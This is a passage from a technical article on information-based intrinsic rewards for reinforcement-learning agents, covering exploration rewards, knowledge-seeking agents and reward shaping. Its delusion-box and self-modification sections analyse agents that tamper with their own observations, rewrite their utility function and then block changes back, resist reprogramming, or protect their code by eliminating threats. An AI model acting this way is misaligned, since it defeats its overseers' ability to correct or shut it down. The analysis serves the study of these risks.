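But Viteri and colleagues show that absolute change and the Hellinger reward fail in another example. The world is described by four fair bits, so there are sixteen equally likely worlds. At the start, the agent can either learn all four bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

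| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared distance | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

The reason is easiest to see when the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. When the agent learns one bit, half of the remaining worlds lose all their probability and the other half double theirs. These changes add up to 1, however many worlds remain. If the agent instead learns which of sixteen equally likely worlds is true in one update, fifteen worlds lose 1/16 each and the true one gains 15/16, for a total of 15/8. The agent can never earn more than 2 from a single update, but it can earn 1 for every bit by learning them one at a time.

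With discounting, the absolute-change reward still favors the three stages when γ is above about 0.56, and the Hellinger reward does when γ is above about 0.85. The seller rewarded for absolute change also gained by delaying, but the buyer eventually learned everything, whereas this agent permanently gives up a bit of information.

Viteri and colleagues' theorem about finitely many worlds explains why information gain and squared distance avoid the problem. One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, its history can be garbled into a close imitation of whatever the other would have observed, in every possible world. The theorem assumes that every world has a positive prior and that the agent's total reward is the undiscounted expected rise in some continuous, strictly convex score of its beliefs, such as negative entropy or the sum of squared probabilities. Under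 these assumptions, a policy that explores strictly better than another always receives more reward. This holds even if no policy can identify the true world.

The proof shows that if a garbled history has nearly as high an expected score as the original, one can reconstruct the original from it with a small average error. If the least likely world has prior probability *a*, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/*a* in any single world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.1% means an error of at most 1.6% in any one of them.

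The alarm machine has infinitely many possible worlds, with priors that shrink toward zero, so this step fails. After ten silent checks, an agent that skipped inspection thinks there is about a 0.1% chance that the alarm will still ring. Its uncertainty keeps shrinking, and its undiscounted information gain approaches 2 bits, the same as if it had inspected. Without discounting, information gain therefore gives the agent no reason to inspect, although no finite number of silent checks can rule out a later alarm.

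Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that is always higher for strictly better exploration, even with infinitely many worlds. It adds up how badly the agent's history imitates what other policies would have observed. But they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every computable policy.

They tested a simplified version on 22 small sets of worlds by planning three steps ahead and measuring how well the results could imitate four-step histories. It did better than squared distance in 18 sets, worse in two and equally well in two. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins over squared distance, and they do not claim that their score is better in general. All these results concern policies that maximize a reward exactly, which a trained agent may not find.

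### Manufacturing uncertainty

An agent rewarded for resolving uncertainty might try to create more of it. An exact Bayesian agent cannot increase its expected reward this way if the set of possible worlds is fixed and it is rewarded only for learning which one is actual. Its expected total information gain cannot exceed its initial entropy, and no action can raise its expected uncertainty about which world is actual.

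The guarantee lapses if the reward also covers things that the agent can change. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin without looking, then looks and earns 1 bit, then flips it again. Let *b<sub>t</sub>* be its beliefs about the current state after its *t*th observation, and *b<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> its beliefs just before that observation, when it has already acted. The expected total is now

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[IG_t] = H(b_0) - \mathbb{E}[H(b_n)] + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[H(b_t^-) - H(b_{t-1})\big]$$

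The last sum is the uncertainty added between observations. It is 0 in a fixed world, but each unseen flip adds 1 bit, so the agent can collect as many bits as it has time for.

This exploit and the similar die example in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* are derived from the formula, not from experiments.

*Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) gives another hypothetical example, a more practical one. A robot is unsure of its position, and moving fast makes it less sure than moving slowly does. Its sensors provide the same number of bits after either move. Lauri and colleagues conclude that information gain favors the fast move. But they define information gain by comparing beliefs just before and just after the sensor reading, so the two moves earn the same reward, even though the fast one leaves the robot less sure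 of its position.

If the sensors revealed the robot's exact position, the fast move would earn more than the slow one because it leaves more to find out. Lauri and colleagues prefer to penalize the uncertainty that remains after the reading, which makes the slow move better in their example.

An agent's available actions determine whether the exploit is possible. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020), an agent chooses which sensors to read and earns reward at each step for reducing its uncertainty about a hidden variable. It can't profit from added uncertainty unless it can also disturb the variable.

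*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) defines information gain for a search agent as the reduction in its uncertainty about the answer to a question. The gains at each step add up to the total reduction, so under that definition an agent's loss from confusing itself would cancel its gain from later clearing up that confusion.

#### Forgetting

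The guarantee also assumes that the agent never forgets. If the agent read the ledger of ten coin flips, forgot the results and read it again, it would earn 10 bits each time.

Agents rewarded for prediction error can forget what they learned earlier. *Never Forget* (2019) reports that this forgetting caused sudden drops in performance after long training, and attributes it to the task of predicting the next video frame. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) describes the same problem in random network distillation, where a predictor network learns to match the output of a network with fixed random weights. The predictor learns mainly about recently visited states, so its error can rise again on older ones, and the agent may then treat them as new. Training the predictor on stored examples of earlier states reduces the problem.

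According to *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023), earlier work overlooked forgetting because reinforcement learning environments reset so often. Each reset returns the agent to the start, where it refreshes what it knows.

These cases are accidents of training. That an agent might learn to bring about its own forgetting is only a prediction from the formula.

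The remedies for noise do not necessarily prevent this. Bhaskara and Wang start from a total that subtracts any increase in error on transitions the agent has already seen, so forgetting would reduce its reward. But evaluating that total at every step takes too much computation, so they instead reward the agent with the current error minus the critic's estimate. That reward can rise again when the model forgets.

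#### Approximate beliefs

Most practical agents cannot update exactly by Bayes' rule, and an approximation can create information gain that never runs out. Suppose an agent's software cannot store a probability above 90%. The agent is 90% sure that the left lever is the correct one, and the oracle confirms this. The agent's confidence rises to 100%, it earns 0.15 bits, and the software then stores 90% again. The agent can earn another 0.15 bits each time it returns to the oracle.

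VIME has a similar gap. It estimates each reward separately from its later retraining, so the changes it rewards are not exactly the changes it keeps, and the rewards need not add up to what the agent has learned.

This argument is also only a derivation. The closest experimental evidence comes from Hou and colleagues' car task. There, the agent rewarded for disagreement between models covered a third less of the space once it could trigger noise. Disagreement approximates information gain, and an exact reward for learning how the car behaves would give the agent no reason to trigger noise it already understood. But some of the drop would occur even in an agent with no interest in noise, because the car stands still whenever the agent triggers noise.

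#### A changing world

New uncertainty can also appear without any action by the agent. Suppose a valve has a 1% chance of switching between open and closed at each step. An agent that checks it at every step earns about 0.08 bits per check, forever. The agent would earn 1 bit per check from a valve with a 50% chance of switching, so it would rather watch that one.

If the task depends on the valve, the designer may want the agent to check it. But the agent earns the same reward if the valve is connected to nothing. This case is also only a derivation, as is Lidayan and colleagues' example of a television that endlessly shows new images.

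*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls such behavior "camping on a toy" and suggests that changes to the agent probably cannot prevent it under any information-based reward. This claim is too pessimistic for an exact Bayesian agent rewarded only for learning fixed facts with finite entropy, because the reward available from its toys eventually runs out. The claim is more plausible for agents rewarded for tracking a changing state.

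The article proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would lose control of its movements, so it would have to leave the toy to find food. Other agents might also disturb it or compete for the same toy. The article presents this as an experiment still to be done. Even if the change works as described, the agent could return to the toy after each meal.

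## Knowledge-seeking agents and self-modification

An exact Bayesian agent rewarded only for learning fixed facts would avoid most of these exploits. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) worked out what such an agent would do if it had no task and might be in any computable world. Orseau places the agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data. Unlike AIXI, the agent needs no teacher to decide what earns reward, because its only aim is to find out which world it is in.

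### Ruling out possible worlds

The agent represents each possible world as a computer program that takes in actions and returns observations. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so simpler worlds start out more likely. In the first version every program is deterministic, and an observation either fits a program or rules it out. Let ρ(*h*) be the total prior weight of the programs that fit the history *h*. The agent's utility is

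$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

so it gains by ruling out as much weight as it can. Suppose the only thing it doesn't know is what the ledger of ten coin flips says, and all 1,024 possible records are equally likely. Reading the ledger then raises its utility from −1 to −1/1,024. A second form of the utility, −log<sub>2</sub> ρ(*h*), rises by 1 bit with each flip.

The second form rewards surprisal, whose expected value is the entropy of the agent's next observation. This works well if the world is deterministic. But if the agent watches the screen of random bits, each new bit rules out the programs that predicted the opposite, and there are always more programs that disagree about the next one. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau conceded that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this "self-delusion".

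Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, removed the problem with two changes. The possible worlds now include random ones, so "the screen shows fair random bits" is a single hypothesis, which makes 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent also earns reward for information gain instead of entropy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give formulas for both agents. Let *e* stand for everything the agent will observe in the rest of its life under some policy, ν(*e*) for the probability of *e* in world ν, *w*<sub>ν</sub> for the agent's current belief in that world, and ξ(*e*) for the average of ν(*e*) with those weights. The two values of the policy are

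$$V_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_e \xi(e)\,\log_2 \xi(e)$$

$$V_{\text{information}} = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\,\log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

For the same policy, the entropy-seeking agent's expected reward exceeds the information-seeking agent's by the randomness that would remain if the agent knew its world. In deterministic worlds this is 0, so the two agents have the same objective. Suppose the screen shows 8 random bits per step, and in each of 100 steps the agent can either watch the screen or read one flip from the ledger. The entropy-seeking agent watches the screen at every step and expects 800 bits. Reading the ledger's 10 flips would gain it 10 bits but forgo 80 from the screen, a net loss of 70. The information-seeking agent reads the ledger for 10 bits and gains nothing from the screen.

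The entropy-seeking agent can also go wrong when there is no noise source. Some programs stop without producing further output, so the probabilities of the next observation may add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter describe two equally likely worlds. One action produces an observation only 10% of the time, but that observation reveals which world is real. Another action produces an observation half the time, but the observation is the same in both worlds. Without rescaling, the first action scores 0.43 and the second 0.5, so the agent chooses the second and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 changes the scores to 1 and 0.

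### Untaken actions and traps

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but may stay wrong about actions it never tries. Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

The reason is easiest to see with finitely many possible worlds. If a button does different things in two worlds that the agent still considers plausible, pressing it has a positive expected information gain. The agent's initial uncertainty limits the total gain, so the agent cannot keep finding such differences of any fixed size forever. It stops pressing buttons only when it can predict what nearly all of them would do.

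It may still be uncertain which world it is in, because a program in which every emerald turns blue a million years from now fits all the evidence until then. According to Leike and Hutter, in deterministic computable worlds the policies of both agents eventually become as good as the best available, each by its own measure.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau explains in the interview that the agent gives no value to jumping into a trap because it is rewarded for what it learns, and it would learn nothing more there. By contrast, an agent whose goal was to predict all its future observations could jump into a trap where it would see the same thing forever, whatever it did, because its predictions would then be perfect.

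A knowledge-seeking agent treats a suspected trap differently from a known one. Suppose a door has a 50% chance of leading to a trap and a 50% chance of leading to a room that holds 4 bits, while the agent still has 10 bits to read in the ledger. Opening the door first is worth 1 bit for learning what is behind it, plus a 50% chance of getting the remaining 14 bits, or 8 bits in expectation. Reading the ledger first and then opening the door is worth 10 + 1 + 2 = 13. An agent with enough time will therefore put off the dangerous experiment, but it will open the door once it has nothing safer left to learn. This behavior follows from the definition of the agent's utility and is consistent with the result about traps, but it limits how much safety one can expect from that result.

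### Three agents on a grid

Neither agent is computable, but Leike and Hutter prove that for finite lifetimes each can be approximated in the same sense as AIXI, by a program whose successive guesses eventually stop changing. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, tests much simpler versions in a 10-by-10 maze. The agents planned six steps ahead, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Two of the agents sought entropy, using the two forms of Orseau's 2011 utility, and the third sought information gain. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time.

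In the first set of runs, the agents knew the maze and were unsure only where the dispenser was. Once they found it, they had nothing more to learn, but its rewards were still random. Each reward had about 0.81 bits of entropy, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed beside the dispenser. The information-seeking agent had no reason to prefer any square, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze.

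The difference was much larger when the agents also had to learn the layout. All three explored more than before, but the information-seeking agent explored far more than the other two. In one run it found the dispenser within 36 steps, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It then kept revisiting squares, because its model treated each square as a separate unknown that it could always estimate a little better. Aslanides and colleagues also describe a square that produces random observations. If the set of possible observations is large enough, an entropy-seeking agent stays there indefinitely.

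These experiments confirm the definitions' predictions in mazes where the agent's model was accurate and nothing could harm it. They don't test what happens when the agent can interfere with its own sensors or program.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine an agent that can control what it observes through a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent chooses an action and also writes a short program for the box. The box runs this program on the real observation and passes the output to the agent. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut a capable agent might use to manipulate its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

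Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they value.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists. If *P* is its probability for the box and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using it, using the box is worth at least *P* per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*). The agent therefore uses the box by the time

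$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will do so once it is more than two-thirds sure. It can leave the rest of its observations intact, so it still sees the world accurately.

A goal-seeking agent earns a single reward of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. The box can display those observations directly. If using the box takes 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 10, the agent prefers the box when it assigns the box a probability above 2<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.8%.

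A prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it sets the box to display something perfectly predictable, such as an endless sequence of zeros. Both this agent and the goal-seeking one have to replace their real observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a display it has written itself. Every program that contains a working delusion box predicts that display, so seeing it cannot rule out any of them. To learn more, the agent has to let real observations through. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which still allows occasional use. Their conclusion is about an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, though its utility still depends on what its observations rule out. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that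 has to learn the environment to behave similarly, but they do not prove it.

In the interview, Orseau argued more generally that an agent can fake a reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. This holds for an exact Bayesian agent rewarded for learning fixed facts, but not for the 2011 agent if the box can be connected to a source of random bits, which the agent does not know in advance. The argument can also fail for an agent that forgets. Orseau and Ring studied agents whose memories the environment can rewrite, and Orseau reported that such agents generally have difficulty noticing the changes.

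### When the agent's code can change

So far, nothing the agent does can harm it. In a companion paper, which Ring and Orseau summarize, the agent can modify its own code. This makes it mortal in the sense that it can turn itself into something that no longer pursues its utility. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also lets the environment rewrite the agent's code.

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which receives a reward of 1 at each step when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent benefits from learning about dangers, but it may stop exploring too soon. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action, so it would never find out if the danger later disappeared.

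The reinforcement-learning agent turns into a survival agent if its code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. With its original code, an optimal agent uses the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. It therefore gets 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility. It needs nothing else from the outside world except that its code be left unchanged.

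The prediction-seeking agent also comes to care mainly about survival, but it has to look at the world to avoid threats, and looking causes prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might pursue its goal directly, or first make itself safe and then turn to the box, depending on the goal. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because a simpleton in its place would stop investigating. But it needs more than survival to earn reward. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a related agent that earns a reward of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If changing the agent's code would leave it with only predictable observations, it can earn reward only while its code is intact. Even then, it earns nothing where it predicts every observation correctly.

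A knowledge-seeking agent and a survival agent would act differently when offered a fatal experiment. Suppose the knowledge-seeking agent can learn 30 more bits safely, and 50 bits from a measurement that will destroy it just after it reads the result. With enough time, it collects the 30 bits and then makes the measurement, for a total of 80 bits, whereas the survival agent never makes the measurement.

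Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and "arguments", and say they give proofs only where possible. Their argument about the reinforcement-learning agent assumes there is only one alternative program, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent relies on a different, simpler agent. The arguments are good evidence about which incentives exist, but they don't show how strong those incentives would be in a world with many possible modifications.

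### Rewriting one's own goal

An agent that has no use for a delusion box might still rewrite its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface. The AI discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and the command changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. After that, it only has to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

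Whether the agent submits the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how a modification would change its later behavior and judges the results by its current utility function. An agent that judged the results by its future utility function would expect perfect scores and submit the command. One that did not anticipate the effect on its behavior would have no reason to avoid the command.

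For agents that meet both conditions, Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying. In 2012 Bill Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal policy is non-modifying. The stronger result matters for safety because an agent might otherwise choose an optimal policy that involves self-modification. The theorem supports Steve Omohundro's older argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it.

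Knowledge-seeking makes no difference here. Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent expects to gain 0.2 bits at each of the next 100 steps. The command is worth 100 under the new function, compared with 20 for continuing to learn. It is worth nothing under the current function if the modified agent would stop investigating. The agent's designers can remove the incentive to modify itself only by having it use the current function, and they could do the same for an agent with any other goal.

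In these models, an agent can change its policy or utility function, but its beliefs are assumed to stay intact. For a knowledge-seeking agent, tampering with beliefs is the more obvious shortcut. Erasing its memory gains the agent nothing if its utility depends on everything it has actually observed, but if the program calculates reward from the agent's currently stored beliefs, the agent can erase them and be rewarded again for learning the same information.

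A real agent would also have to predict how its modified versions will behave. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a model similar to Orseau and Ring's to study agents that approve a modification only if they can find a suitable proof about it. This is difficult because a system needs enough power to reason about itself to approve even obviously good changes, but too much of that power makes it inconsistent, and it might then approve obviously bad ones.

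### Is it a good design for general AI?

Ring and Orseau suggest that anyone building a general AI may do best to make it knowledge-seeking, because the knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of their four that behaves as designed. But it is designed only to seek knowledge, whereas the chess player at least started with a task that somebody wanted done. Someone who wants a disease cured would get an agent that studies the disease for as long as there is something to learn and has no interest in the patients.

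The knowledge-seeking agent's advantage over other agents is also smaller than it looks. Orseau suggested, without being certain, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a utility function can take the agent's own actions into account, which can prevent the agent from manipulating its reward signal. For example, a goal-seeking agent could count a victory only if it had not used the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent cannot do this because its utility depends on observations alone. Such a function may be very hard to write for a complicated goal, so knowledge-seeking still has the advantage that its designers don't have to describe anything in the world.

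The same independence makes the agent hard to control. Orseau presents it as completely autonomous, with no need for a teacher, so people cannot correct it through rewards. It would also resist being reprogrammed whenever the new program would learn less. The agent is more useful as a component of BayesExp, which follows its policy during bursts of exploration.

### Would a curious AI keep people around?

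When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be a maximally curious one that tried to understand the universe. He said such an AI would favor humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He has since more often described the aim as a maximally truth-seeking AI.

Nate Soares rejects this kind of argument in a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, which does not mention xAI. He writes that even if an AI were curious, keeping humans around would not be the most effective or efficient way to satisfy its curiosity. He calls the point a digression and doesn't defend it there, but the theory of information rewards shows what the claim depends on.

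People would certainly be informative to an AI that knew little about them. An information-seeking agent would also have a reason to be careful with them at first, because it cannot study what it has destroyed. Musk's argument is strongest if keeping people took almost none of the agent's resources and they kept producing things it could not predict, since it might then leave them alone for a very long time.

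But the agent would keep people only if they were more informative than anything else it could do with the same land, energy and materials. Suppose a town gives the agent 100 bits a day at first and 10 a day once the agent understands it well, while a particle detector on the same site would give 50. The agent would keep the town for a while and then replace it with the detector. A second town would teach it less than the first, since people have much in common, so the agent might need only a sample of humanity even if it found people highly informative.

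Some human behavior follows patterns that the agent can learn, and the agent learns less from these as its model improves. Some may be irreducible noise, which has no value to an information-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent would value the noise, but a random number generator would supply it using fewer resources.

The agent would also care about people's well-being, freedom or happiness only as far as they affected what it could learn. It would prefer running a cruel experiment on people to leaving them in peace if the experiment gave more bits of information.

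Changing the aim from curiosity to truth does not avoid these problems if truth means accurate beliefs. An agent rewarded for the logarithmic score of its final forecast has the same goal as one rewarded for total information gain, so it would make the same choice between the town and the detector. If "truth-seeking" instead means telling users the truth, an AI could have this property without wanting to preserve those users.

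## Designing information rewards that preserve the best policy

A designer who wants an agent to gather information only for the sake of a task needs a bonus that speeds up learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. One way to do this is to reward the agent early for making progress and subtract an equivalent amount later. The early reward can guide an agent that is still learning, but the later subtraction ensures that it gives no policy an advantage over another.

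### Potential-based shaping

The designer chooses a potential Φ, a score for how promising each situation is. When the agent's history changes from *h* to *h*′, it receives a bonus on top of its task reward:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(h') - \Phi(h)$$

Over the agent's whole life, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)\big] = -\Phi(h_0)$$

Assuming γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so only the first remains. The agent cannot change its starting point, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return.

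Suppose Φ is 10 beside a door and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. The agent receives a reward of 9 for reaching the door, a penalty of 1 for each further step beside it, and a penalty of 10 for leaving. Whether the agent stays forever or leaves at once, the discounted penalties total 9, which cancels the reward for reaching the door.

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such bonuses preserve the best policies when the potential depends on the physical state. Lidayan and colleagues extended this to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, and therefore on what it has learned. They proved that a bonus preserves the best learning algorithm in every Bayes-adaptive decision process if and only if it has this form.

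To prove the "only if" part, they take a bonus that lacks the form and build a problem in which it misleads the agent. They define Φ(*h*) as minus the total bonus the agent would collect by idling forever after *h*. At some step, the bonus must differ from γΦ(*h*′) − Φ(*h*) by an amount Δ, which we can take to be positive. The agent chooses once between taking that step, for a task reward of *r*, and starting to idle immediately, for a task reward of *r* + Δ/2. Nothing it does later earns any task reward. Idling immediately is better by Δ/2 without the bonus and worse by Δ/2 with it.

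This shows that other bonuses can mislead an agent in some problem, though not necessarily in every one. A bonus that preserves the best policy also preserves that policy's shortcomings, so the impatient caterpillar would still never check the bush.

The bonus makes no difference to an agent that correctly adds up all its future rewards. It can help a learner with poor estimates of where its actions lead, because it improves those estimates before any task reward arrives. It would not help the naive caterpillar, which compares fixed plans exactly, because the bonus would raise every plan's value by the same amount.

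An agent that looks only a few steps ahead may miss the later deductions, but Lidayan and colleagues bound how much return it can lose as a result. If γ = 0.9 and neither rewards nor potentials exceed 1 in size, an agent that plans 50 steps ahead loses at most about 0.10 from a return that could be as high as 10.

### Negative entropy as the potential

To reward information, let Φ(*h*) = −*H*(*h*), where *H*(*h*) is the agent's remaining uncertainty about its world. Without discounting, the bonus is *H*(*h*) − *H*(*h*′), the fall in entropy, whose expected value is the expected information gain. With discounting, the fall in entropy no longer has the required form:

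$$H(h) - H(h') = \Phi(h') - \Phi(h) = \underbrace{\gamma\,\Phi(h') - \Phi(h)}_{\text{shaping}} + \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(h')}_{\text{extra payment}}$$

At every step, the extra reward term subtracts 1 − γ for each bit of uncertainty the agent still has. Apart from a constant, this rewards certainty, and it can change the best policy.

Take the ledger of ten coin flips, with γ = 0.9 and one step to read it all:

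| | Reads the ledger at once | Never reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 10, then nothing | nothing |
| Discounted total | 10 | 0 |
| Shaped bonus | 10, then nothing | 1 at every step |
| Discounted total | 10 | 10 |

It may seem odd to pay an agent for leaving the ledger unread, but this is what removes the incentive to read it.

If the agent's life ends after *n* steps, the sum also includes a final term:

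$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(h_n) - \Phi(h_0)$$

The agent can affect the final potential by ending the episode more or less certain. So even undiscounted information gain, which has the required form at each step, rewards the agent for how certain it is at the end. The usual fix is to set the final potential to 0, so that the last step rewards the agent for all its remaining uncertainty, as if it had just learned everything.

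With this correction, the mixed agent at the levers receives a total bonus of 0.05 × 10.469, or about 0.52, whatever it reads. Like the task agent, it would not give up any reward to read the ledger. If the potential included its uncertainty about the coin, it also could not gain by flipping a coin without looking and then looking at it, because the flip would reduce its reward by as much as looking would increase it.

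Lidayan and colleagues tested their theorem in meta-reinforcement learning, where an outer program trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn within each new one. In each task the agent had ten pulls on two levers, one that rewarded it 10% of the time and one that rewarded it 90% of the time. Without a bonus, the agents at first switched levers too often and improved only gradually. The researchers therefore used as the potential the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever rewarded it first, and reset it to 0 after the tenth pull.

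With this bonus, the agents improved faster and still learned the best strategy. When the pull count was itself the bonus, they learned to stick with the first lever that paid, even if it was the bad one. One time in ten, an agent that pulls levers at random until one pays will find the bad one first.

### Learning over many episodes

Much of reinforcement learning trains a policy on the same environment over many episodes. What the agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next, so Lidayan and colleagues object to resetting an information-based potential after each one. Without a reset, a policy that starts an episode of *N* steps at training step *t* has an expected total return of

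$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{total}}] = \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{task}}] - \Phi(h_t) + \gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(h_{t+N})]$$

The last term favors policies that raise the potential. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this advantage eventually becomes negligible if the potential is bounded and never falls. Such a potential must level off, so after enough training, a policy that maximizes the total return is arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. When an episode ends early, the agent must still receive the bonuses for the missing steps, because the proof assumes episodes of equal length.

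They say this class naturally includes information gain, but negative entropy doesn't strictly qualify, because some news, such as a "right" hint, raises the agent's entropy. The designer could instead use the lowest entropy reached so far, provided the entropy has a lower limit. The entropy of a belief about the exact weighting of a coin has no lower limit.

In one experiment, an agent chose among 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, of 10 per pull. When the agent received a potential-based bonus, with the number of different levers tried as the potential, it tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still learned to pull the right one every time. Another agent received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls, and it kept switching between the right lever and others. If the entropy is in nats, a single wrong pull reduces the reward by 10 once but adds about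 3.3 to the bonus at each of ten steps.

Lidayan and colleagues also used a car that must rock back and forth to escape a valley, losing 1 point per step until it does. They tried three bonuses:

- A bonus for distance from the bottom got the car farther uphill early on, but it then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus.
- Using the current distance as a potential preserved the best policy but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the car had to pay whenever it rolled back.
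- Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far helped the car reach the goal sooner, and it did not learn to avoid it.

A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but choosing a useful potential still depends on what the designer knows about the task.

A bonus that causes the noisy-TV problem can sometimes be converted too. In a world of eight states, with a random "television" near the start and a reward at the far end, agents with a strong enough prediction-error bonus learned to watch the television and earned almost no task reward. Lidayan and colleagues replaced the bonus with two potentials. One was a fixed model's error in each state, which made unfamiliar states attractive. The other was a smoothed record of the learning model's best accuracy on a fixed set of transitions. Agents with these potential-based bonuses found the reward faster than agents with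 no bonus and did not get stuck at the television.

### Other ways to put the task first

The simplest alternative is to shrink the bonus over time, which also lowers the limit on how much task reward the agent can lose because of it. But if the bonus fades before the agent has found any task reward, it may stop helping too soon.

A designer can also make the task reward a constraint. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected information gain *I*(π) among those whose expected task reward *R*(π) is close enough to the best possible:

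$$\max_\pi I(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge R^* - \delta$$

With δ = 0.05, the agent at the levers would read the ledger for free but would not pay 0.2 for it. It might pay 0.11 for the oracle, because doing so lowers its expected payoff by only 0.01. The difficulty is that *R*\*, the best possible task reward, is usually unknown until the agent has done much of its learning.

Information can also determine how often an agent explores without being part of its reward. Inq, the agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, normally takes the action it expects to bring the most task reward. At every step, though, it may instead follow an "expedition", a plan of *m* steps chosen to maximize expected information gain. The probability of taking the next action of any given expedition is

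$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}[IG]\right\}$$

where η is a constant. The caps ensure that the probabilities of all expeditions, including those begun earlier, add up to at most 1. Inq decides again at each step whether to continue, so it rarely completes a long expedition. For three steps the cap is 1/36, and the chance of choosing the same expedition three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. If Inq always had to finish what it started, its expected reward would drop sharply again and again.

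Inq's probability of exploring approaches zero, for the same reason as the mentored agent's. But Inq never rules out an informative expedition, so it eventually learns what any course of action would do. This makes it strongly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon is bounded. Nobody had known whether any agent could have this property. Inq still gives up task reward to learn irrelevant facts such as the ledger, and its guarantee brings the risk of destruction or incapacitation described earlier.

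### Paying search agents for information about the answer

Language models that search for answers over several turns often learn from a single reward for the final answer. A common training method, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, add a reward for each turn before the final answer. It is the rise in the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

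$$r_t = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{turns } 1 \text{ to } t) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{turns } 1 \text{ to } t-1)$$

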